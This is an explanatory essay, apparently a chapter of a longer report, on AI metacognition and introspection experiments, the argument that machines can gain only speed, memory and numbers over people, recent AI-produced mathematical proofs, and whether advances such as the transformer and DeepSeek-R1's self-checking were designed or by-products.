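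A more accurate model is not necessarily better at assessing itself. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports 224,000 trials that tested four models with a related, information-based measure. Some models' confidence was nearly twice as informative as others', and accuracy did not predict which models' confidence was more informative.

### Confidence and error detection in current models

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and asked them to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. The type-2 AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best model therefore separated its right and wrong answers about as well as the model in the example.

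Scores have risen between generations, but not always because monitoring improved. Google's Gemma went from 0.565 to 0.771 between two versions, mainly because the newer one correctly answered 83 per cent of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. It was almost as confident as before about the rest. Claude Opus went from 0.708 to 0.798 between versions 4.1 and 4.5. On the questions that 4.1 had confidently got wrong and 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81, which is a real gain in monitoring, though 81 is still high.

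Twenty of these models had also taken another test that let them keep or withdraw each answer. Their scores on the two tests had a rank correlation of zero. The tests differed in their questions as well as their format, but a general capacity for self-monitoring should have shown up in both.

Training can make a model's confidence a much better guide to whether its answers are right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

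What the models had learned depended on the questions. On topics close to the training material, their confidence followed accuracy. On more distant ones it followed consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with *M* options, Yax and colleagues define it as

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. If a model gives 97 per cent to one wrong option out of four and 1 per cent to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88. A model that used consistency as a guide would be sure of itself and wrong. This is a serious weakness for the metacognitive view, because a system that is meant to replace its failing methods most needs to detect the errors it makes confidently in unfamiliar fields.

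Models also overlook errors that they are able to correct, because they do not start looking for them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a finding by Tsui (2025) that language models correct a mistake in a user's message but not the same mistake in their own output. Across 14 open models, the failure rate averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3 per cent, to about 7 per cent.

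*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) separates monitoring from control in four fairly small models, using 15,200 samples of their reasoning. When the researchers inserted expressions of doubt, the models tended to leave a mistaken line of reasoning, but they were poor at expressing such doubt themselves. Control was weak too, since they solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even when they had the error's location. Models that picked up a habit of self-checking during reinforcement learning may do better, but Liu and colleagues cite evidence that long reasoning can make a model worse at judging its answers even as the answers improve.

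### Looking inward

A model could estimate its confidence just by recognising that a question looks hard, without any access to its own workings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain the alternative, which philosophers call privileged access. People know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from outward signs.

The evidence that language models have anything similar is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted this better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own internal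 probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

Anthropic tested the question more directly in work first published in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concepts to a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect them. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey used the same text in every trial but added the pattern in only some of them.

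An injected concept also tends to appear in what the model writes, so the model could detect it by reading its own answer. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. In one failed trial, after "ocean" was injected, the model denied that there was any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

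In another test, Lindsey put an irrelevant word into the model's answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, the model tended to call the word intentional. It seems to have used a trace of its earlier state to answer, which is closer to everyday self-monitoring than answering a question about injected thoughts.

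### Detecting that something is odd

Other researchers soon repeated the main result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and the Llama model in 31.7 per cent, and neither reported one in trials without an injection. But the models named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

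The ability arises at a particular stage of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that one model trained only to predict text reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, true detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody had designed that training to produce detection. When the researchers removed the part of a finished model's activity that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything can therefore be a result of its training.

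Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design every trial with an injection is also one in which the model's state is unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

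Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that noticing an internal anomaly does count as introspection if the report depends on the internal state and is more than a direct translation of it into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position. Three models were right 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that the models could locate well. One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported an injection, and another affected which position it named. When the researchers reset the heads that affected reporting, the model was more likely to answer "none", even if the other heads still carried the location.

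A mechanism for this can be quite simple. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed one of nine sentences and trained a basic classifier to find it from a model's internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guessing. By the end of its main training, the model's accuracy had risen to 89.6 per cent. On a network with random parameters, the classifier was still right 37.2 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. A transformer apparently spreads traces of a disturbance before it has learned anything, so a model that locates a disturbance need not have general access to its own workings.

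These experiments answer part of the objection that apparent self-knowledge is only learned talk about minds. Models are trained on a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it, so neither fluent self-description nor firm denial is good evidence of whether they have self-knowledge. In the injection experiments, the text stays the same and only the internal activity changes, so imitation alone cannot explain why the models' reports change. But this ability only detects that something is unusual, and harmless changes can also trigger it. That is useful, but to replace a failing method, a system must also identify which method is failing.

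### More reliable or more able

Even good monitoring might make a system more reliable without giving it a new kind of ability. In the example of the 100 questions, accuracy rose because the model answered fewer of them, and it could do nothing with the 25 it left unanswered. Sending those 25 to a slower, better method would save effort, but using that method on all 100 could give the same answers without monitoring.

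Reliability matters more in long tasks, as it did for the 20-token answers. Suppose a system gets each of 200 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. If it catches and repairs four-fifths of its errors, its chance of completing the task rises from about one in 29,000 to about one in seven or eight. That passes the ability test, but a system that got each step right 99 per cent of the time to begin with would do just as well, so the gain is not unique to metacognition.

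There is little evidence for the view's distinctive claim, that a system could go on improving its own methods. The older architectures can diagnose faults and repair procedures, but only within frameworks that people designed. Liu and colleagues report that language models predict success better than chance, but that these predictions generally do not lead to reliable changes of strategy. Models are also poor at deciding when to persist with a problem and when to move on. A model's parameters do not change during use, so it loses any better strategy it finds unless a separate memory or further training preserves it.

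The survey therefore contains no evidence that any system of 2026 keeps revising its own thinking strategies over time without human help. Such a system could still exist, because most of the studies covered test single answers or short tasks, which would not reveal a slow change of strategy. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, holds that people learn metacognition as a skill, following explicit instructions at first and practising until the process is automatic, but that engineers will have to build it into machines deliberately. The detection of injected concepts is a modest counterexample, because it arose from training for another purpose. Nobody has yet shown that the ability to replace failing methods can arise in the same way.

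## The view that only speed, memory and numbers are left to gain

Some writers think no change in scale, architecture, representation or metacognition could give machines a kind of intelligence beyond people's, because people crossed the last such threshold in intelligence long ago. They accept that machines may become much faster than people, remember far more and run in enormous numbers, but they deny that a machine could have an idea that people could never understand, even with unlimited time and help.

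### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He points out that a system can improve in small steps and then suddenly cover everything of its type. A script with one picture per word needs a new picture for every new word, but an alphabet can spell words nobody has invented yet. A better alphabet might be easier to read, but it couldn't spell any more words. Deutsch argues that human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained.

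The argument draws on the theory of computation. Turing first described a general-purpose computer in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), and he modelled it on a clerk working with pencil and paper. The clerk looks at a symbol, follows one of a short list of rules, writes something down and moves on. The clerk could do everything the machine does, so a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can, including one that runs an AI system.

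Scott Aaronson used this result in the essay *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) to argue that future AIs would not be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. The simplest machines in the theory have a fixed number of internal states and no paper. When checking that the brackets in a formula match, such a machine loses count once too many are open. A machine with unlimited paper doesn't have this problem. There is no higher level above that, because every general-purpose computer can imitate every other, though sometimes slowly. Aaronson concluded that someone who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but we could still follow what they did by replaying it in slow motion.

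Neither part of this argument is quite secure. Genewein and colleagues call the claim that a computer can simulate every physical process a widely accepted conjecture, and mention that the physicist Roger Penrose doubts it. A larger problem is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. A clerk who ran a language model by hand would be in the same position, and might write out a correct proof without understanding it.

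Deutsch recognises that explaining is more than computing, and defends the universality of explanation separately. He argues that if some part of the world were beyond human understanding for a reason that extra speed and memory could not fix, we might as well call it supernatural. This seems too strong, because a fact could have a natural explanation that human brains are bad at forming, just as it could have one that dogs' brains cannot form.

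### Thirty-two million years with a pencil

Another problem with the argument from the clerk is time, since a person with paper could not do what a language model does in any realistic period. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations in a second. At one operation a second, the clerk would need about 32 million years to do as many, or nearly 400,000 lifetimes of 80 years. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion in total, so the clerk would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token.

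Deutsch and Aaronson could reply that this is only a difference in speed, which they have already conceded, and that a person using a computer instead of a pencil can also carry out 10¹⁵ steps in a second. In that case the computer does the work and the person receives the result, which is what Bostrom calls indirect reach. That may be enough if the result is a number, but if it is a plan or a theory, the person still has to understand it.

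Paper is also a limited substitute for memory, because it stores things without making them easier to consider together. Suppose a plan has 1,000 parts and any two of them might conflict. Checking all 499,500 pairs at ten seconds each would take 58 days without sleep. If a conflict appears only when three particular parts are combined, checking the roughly 166 million combinations at the same pace would take 53 years. A mind that could consider the whole plan at once might notice the conflict directly. Bostrom expected quality to matter in this type of problem, but a large enough working memory would provide much of the benefit, so defenders of the view can accept the example.

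They also have a good answer to the growth test, in which a better method eventually beats any fixed gain in speed. People can learn better methods. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI systems had found. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that one was a way to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers in about *n*²·²⁵ steps, compared with the previous record of about *n*²·³⁷. The new method passes the growth test against the old one. But it is now published, so people can use it too, and having it does not make a machine different in kind from them.

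The dispute therefore comes down to whether a machine could use a method that people cannot learn, or a concept that they cannot grasp.

### Concepts closed to a human mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are concepts that human minds cannot form. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that property or theory. A monkey's mind is closed to some things that ours can grasp, and McGinn sees no reason to think that ours can grasp everything.

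McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. We learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observation, and neither method shows us both. He also argues that when people infer something they cannot observe, they model their concept of it on things they can observe, so thinking about brain tissue will only lead to more physical concepts. He concludes that consciousness has a natural explanation that people will never find.

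The step about inference is doubtful. Physicists have formed concepts, such as the quantum state of a particle, that are not much like anything people perceive. Good notation also often lets people reason about things they cannot imagine. No one can picture a space with four dimensions, but the formula for distance is easy to extend, from √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) to √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²), and mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with a thousand dimensions.

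The philosopher Daniel Dennett raises another difficulty in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey cannot even understand questions about electrons, but people do understand the question about consciousness, so their situation is different. This is a fair reply to McGinn's example, but it does not show that nothing is beyond human understanding, because nobody would be asking questions that people could not understand.

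A concept that people cannot grasp would have observable effects, although the idea is easy to mistrust because nobody can describe such a concept. For example, a machine might have a method that worked reliably but that experts could not learn after years of trying, even with the machine's help.

### A single scale for every agent

A different argument against further kinds of intelligence is that every agent has a place on one continuous scale, the Legg-Hutter score. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and both later worked on the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues. An agent's score is

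Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *π* is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment *μ*. An environment here includes a rule for giving rewards, so it is also a task. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight in the total.

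AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, initially gives simpler ones more weight, revises the weights after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate the score exactly. But some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more compute. Genewein and colleagues take this as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum that runs through people and superintelligence to AIXI. They say they do not use the score literally.

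An invented case with only three environments shows how little a new ability can add to the total.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.2875** | **0.2885** |

The second agent always succeeds in environment C, where the first always fails, but its score is only 0.001 higher. The first agent could match that score by raising its reward in environment A from 0.9 to 0.904. Both improvements add the same amount to the score, although only one of them is a new ability. The scale therefore gives no reason to think that differences in kind have run out.

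The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that there is a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do. The Legg-Hutter score does rank all agents, but the ranking partly depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose one agent earns 0.8 in environment A and 0.2 in B, while another earns 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. With the weights in the table, the first agent scores higher, by 0.225 to 0.2. If another language made A's program longer than B's and so swapped their weights, the second would score higher, by 0.25 to 0.15.

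Kelly's objection does not apply when one agent is better at everything, because that agent ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Kelly expects machines to have many kinds of thinking that people lack and denies only that anyone can rank them, so the objection does not support the view that only speed, memory and numbers are left to gain.

### What digital minds have more of

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities in virtually every domain of human interest, which is broad enough to avoid most of Kelly's objection. This definition excludes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than any person but does little else. The system must also outperform the tens of thousands of experts described earlier, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter definition, under which a system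 is an ASI only if it does no better with a large group of people helping than it does alone. They thought this might be much harder to meet.

Their list of the advantages that digital systems have over brains is close to what Deutsch or Aaronson would expect.

| Advantage | What it means | Mainly a gain in |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing | Doing more steps in a row, or more at once | Speed |
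| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind, and remembering much of the internet | Memory |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | Speed |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a system together with everything it has learned | Numbers |
| Sharing of experience | Letting every copy learn from what one copy did | Memory and numbers |

All six grow with more compute, and the growth could be very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. After a decade at that rate, there would be enough to run 10 billion copies of a system for each one running today. So a machine could meet their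 definition of ASI without thinking in any new way.

Genewein and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that the gains would be only in quantity. One is that more compute achieves little when a program uses it only to search more. Even in chess, the large gains came from better ways of deciding which moves to consider. The other comes from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little of what is in their heads. A machine that can send and receive vast amounts of data has less need to summarise, so it might form different abstractions or none. Its speed of communication would then change how it represents information. So far, though, models trained on human writing seem able to use human abstractions.

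### A century of running time

Mathematics is a good place to test this view, because proof-checking software can confirm that a result is correct before anyone understands it. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can lead to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for some 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that long. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute.

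These figures suggest that speed and numbers contributed a great deal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of the field relied on computer simulations, they built a solution out of infinitely many layers. Each layer was well behaved, but together they produced an infinite speed. Combining the layers also made the outside force irregular, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

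Shortly before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken the same step with AI help for the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours about their work, though it denies that its staff or agents saw any of it before publication. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

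Mathematicians had said similar things about earlier results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how specialists read ten proofs that OpenAI released in August. One improved the limit on how tightly balls can fit together in a thousand or more dimensions, and depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Another settled an old question in group theory by showing that some groups cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its main step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the step "creative and at the same time elementary". The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), from the same month, attributed most AI advances to counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

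An explanation from Sébastien Bubeck, OpenAI's head of mathematics research, fits this view well. He told The Washington Post (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026) that a hard proof is exhausting because the author has to keep so many things in mind at once, and that AI has an advantage there. He thought AI's weakness was understanding why one does things.

But if memory and stamina were all that mattered, AI should have succeeded sooner, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out to Nature before the major results of the autumn. He was puzzled that models weren't making big discoveries, since they already knew far more mathematics than any person, could reason well and never got tired. Something else had to improve first, perhaps their sense of which ideas to try. People also have that sense, so the delay is not evidence of a new kind of thinking.

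### The code in the Unique Games proof

The best candidate for a new idea is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The problem is called "unique" because each value of *x* allows only one value of *y*. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by choosing one value and working out the rest. The conjecture says that if only 99 per cent of them can hold at once, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1 per cent.

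Attempts to prove this rely on codes that turn a short message into a much longer string, so that someone who reads only a few entries can detect a fake. The Hadamard code has one entry for each subset of the message's bits, recording whether an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1s. The Long Code has an entry for every possible yes-or-no question about the message. For a message of 10 bits, the Hadamard code has 1,024 entries and the Long Code has 2¹⁰²⁴.

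The Long Code's enormous length makes a noise test possible, in which a reader checks a string by comparing the entries for two similar questions. Questions whose answers differ for only a few possible messages will nearly always have the same answer. The test does not suit the ordinary Hadamard code, where adding one bit to the selection reverses the entry whenever that bit is a 1, so even a perfect string would often fail.

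Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for about 17 years, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published the next day, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called the construction "alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI model. After several weeks of study, she still regarded the new code as the main innovation, but now described it plainly as "Hadamard with a noise test" (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*).

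Few people know the earlier attempts as well as Moshkovitz, so her judgement deserves a lot of weight. The proof contains a construction that experts had not found, and it gets around the limits of both older codes. But her description of it combines the names of two familiar things that do not naturally fit together. Mathematicians often get new ideas by combining familiar ones, so the step may be both a new idea and a combination of known ideas.

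People were also making progress on the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and rushed to publish a result with two colleagues. *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, says they had used a new code of their own to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. If a machine reaches a result a few years before people do, it is faster than they are, but that is poor evidence that it has a different kind of mind.

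Aaronson thinks the same about a conjecture on the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an Anthropic model. Aaronson thought people would very likely have found one within some more years. An October result on building quantum operations surprised him more, because the answer was the opposite of what most experts had expected. A wrong expectation can keep people from looking in the right place for a long time, and an AI system that is able to try everything relies less on expectations.

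### Whether people can follow the proofs

On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that people apparently still understood almost none of the results that OpenAI had just released. By 4 November, Moshkovitz could lecture on the Unique Games proof for three hours. She had studied it with Minzer, with Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture, and with other leading specialists and an AI model. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture became clear even sooner, and four computer scientists had already written an explanation of it by the time Aaronson reported the news.

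This is good evidence for Deutsch's view. Experts called a machine's construction alien, and about a month later one of them was teaching it. If the proof had depended on a concept people could not grasp, their efforts to understand it should have stalled. But the evidence is limited to a few famous problems, all posed by people. Machines trained on human mathematics and given human questions are not very likely to need concepts that people cannot form.

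The number of results is a more immediate problem than their difficulty. Aaronson counted 372 major results in the October release, which OpenAI produced in a few weeks. If each took four experts a month to understand, the whole release would take 124 years of expert work. People may be able to understand any one of these proofs but never keep up with all of them. Speed and numbers alone could then leave people relying on mathematics that none of them had understood.

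## Whether past advances in AI were designed, by-products or luck

None of these views about what a difference in kind consists of settles how one would come about. Engineers might produce one by design, as a by-product of other work, or by luck. Past advances in AI are the best evidence, but they are easy to misread because something that now looks designed for its purpose may have started out as something else. Biologists have the same problem with the parts of animals and have developed some vocabulary for it.

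### Spandrels and exaptations

A thing's current use does not show why it exists, because it may be a spandrel, a by-product of a structure built for another reason. Gould and Lewontin (1979) took the word from architecture in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches that meet at right angles, which leaves tapering triangular spaces between them. The builders wanted a dome on arches, and the spaces came with it. Artists filled these spandrels with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

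The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the builders could have filled those corners in other ways, so the spandrels were partly a choice. Critics replied that he had underrated the structural reasons for the spandrels' shape. Either way, his objection suggests checking any claim about by-products by asking whether other designs with the same aim would have had the same result.

An exaptation is a useful feature that natural selection did not build for its present use. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) coined the word and illustrated it with a common account of how birds came to fly. In that account, feathers first kept the animals warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped them catch insects, and those feathers later made flight possible. The African black heron now also uses its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. The term also covers features that selection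 did not build at all, such as the open seams in a young mammal's skull. The seams help the head through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too.

Training a network resembles natural selection, since the computer keeps the changes that improve the network's score. Some abilities will be like feathers, which were useful from the start and later turned out to be good for something else. Others will be like spandrels, by-products that don't improve the score. Further training of the same kind should strengthen an ability that improves the score, while a spandrel might disappear when engineers change the design.

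Even the size of the human brain may have been a by-product. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of six species of humans and their extinct relatives. In the model, selection acts directly on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovary, and brain size increases as a by-product. The real history may have been different, but the model shows that the largest known gap in intelligence could have arisen without selection for intelligence.

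Gould and Lewontin's main complaint about their colleagues was that stories about origins are easy to invent. One researcher had put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions and found that the resident males attacked it less each time. He attributed this to males having less reason to fear rivals once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might have recognised the dummy, and that nobody had tested males that first saw it after the eggs were laid. Accounts of advances in AI, including those given by the builders, deserve the same suspicion. But engineers can check their accounts more easily than biologists can, because they can repeat the training with one thing changed.

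### The transformer

The transformer began as an attempt to make translation programs better and cheaper to train. In 2017 these programs typically used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so these networks make poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, says that a chip can spend 99 per cent of its time reading parameters from memory unless it processes many items together. He heard colleagues in the hallway suggest replacing LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network, with attention, and enthusiastically agreed.

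*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared the designs on three points: how much calculation each layer needs, how much of it can happen in parallel, and how many steps separate distant words. Uszkoreit's announcement for a wider audience, *Transformer* (2017), illustrates the last point with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to read every word from "bank" to "river" before it can tell which kind of bank this is, whereas a transformer can compare the two words directly, however far apart they are.

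The transformer did what its designers wanted. They measured its translations by BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one, out of 100. From English to German, the smaller of their two main models scored 27.3. The previous best was 26.4, from a combination of several models that took about 23 times as much computation to train. The larger transformer scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

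Vaswani and colleagues also expected the transformer to be useful beyond translation. It did well at analysing the grammar of English sentences, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video. But neither their paper nor Uszkoreit's announcement mentions the possibility that a model could learn a new task from a few examples. Shazeer later told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another.

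The transformer is therefore a clear case of exaptation. Its largest version in 2017 had 213 million parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 800 times as many. Its builders wanted a design that trained efficiently on parallel chips for use in translation, but that efficiency also made growth on this scale affordable. Barron and colleagues describe the same pattern in nervous systems, with savings coming first and new abilities later.

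### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. The ability was a by-product in the sense that no part of the training score depended on following such examples.

GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt was not a surprise. GPT-2 had already shown some ability to do tasks without special training, and OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to find out whether a larger model would learn better this way. Its developers explained that ordinary text contains many runs of similar items, such as lists of sums, corrected spellings or phrases with their translations, and a model that detects what the items have in common will predict the next one better.

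Under this explanation, in-context learning is more like a feather than a spandrel. Picking up a pattern from earlier text lowers the training loss, so training favours it directly. Olsson and colleagues' experiments with induction heads support this, since the loss fell when the heads appeared, and changing the architecture altered when they appeared. Nobody had trained the models for the later use, in which a person writes examples to get a task done.

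By the time of GPT-3, then, OpenAI was deliberately strengthening in-context learning, which was a by-product of training. It is therefore accurate to say both that the ability emerged by itself in training and that OpenAI intended it as part of the project.

### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to designing for reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to improve a model's reasoning without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Such solutions are slow to collect, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes in describing the project. Guo and colleagues also suspected that human examples would stop a model from finding better methods of its own. They started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

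The training rewarded two things. The final answer had to be correct, and the response had to have the right format, with the reasoning marked off from the answer. For each problem the model wrote 16 responses, and the computer compared each response's reward, *r*, with those of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It then made responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all 16 have the right format, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from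 that problem.

On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. (The first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0.) When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 per cent. The model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In Tsui's experiments, the same word made other models correct their own mistakes.

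Guo and colleagues stress that they did not teach the model these habits, but they did ask it to reason before answering, and they capped the length of its responses. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, they doubled the cap to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Someone who saw only the training curve might have mistaken this jump for a spontaneous breakthrough.

The base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model had therefore seen much worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began. By their account, this let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

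The model also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, an unwelcome by-product that probably arose because its base model had learned from both and the reward did not depend on language. When DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, performance fell slightly, so the mixing may have helped a little rather than being a mere spandrel.

### Whether the training added ability

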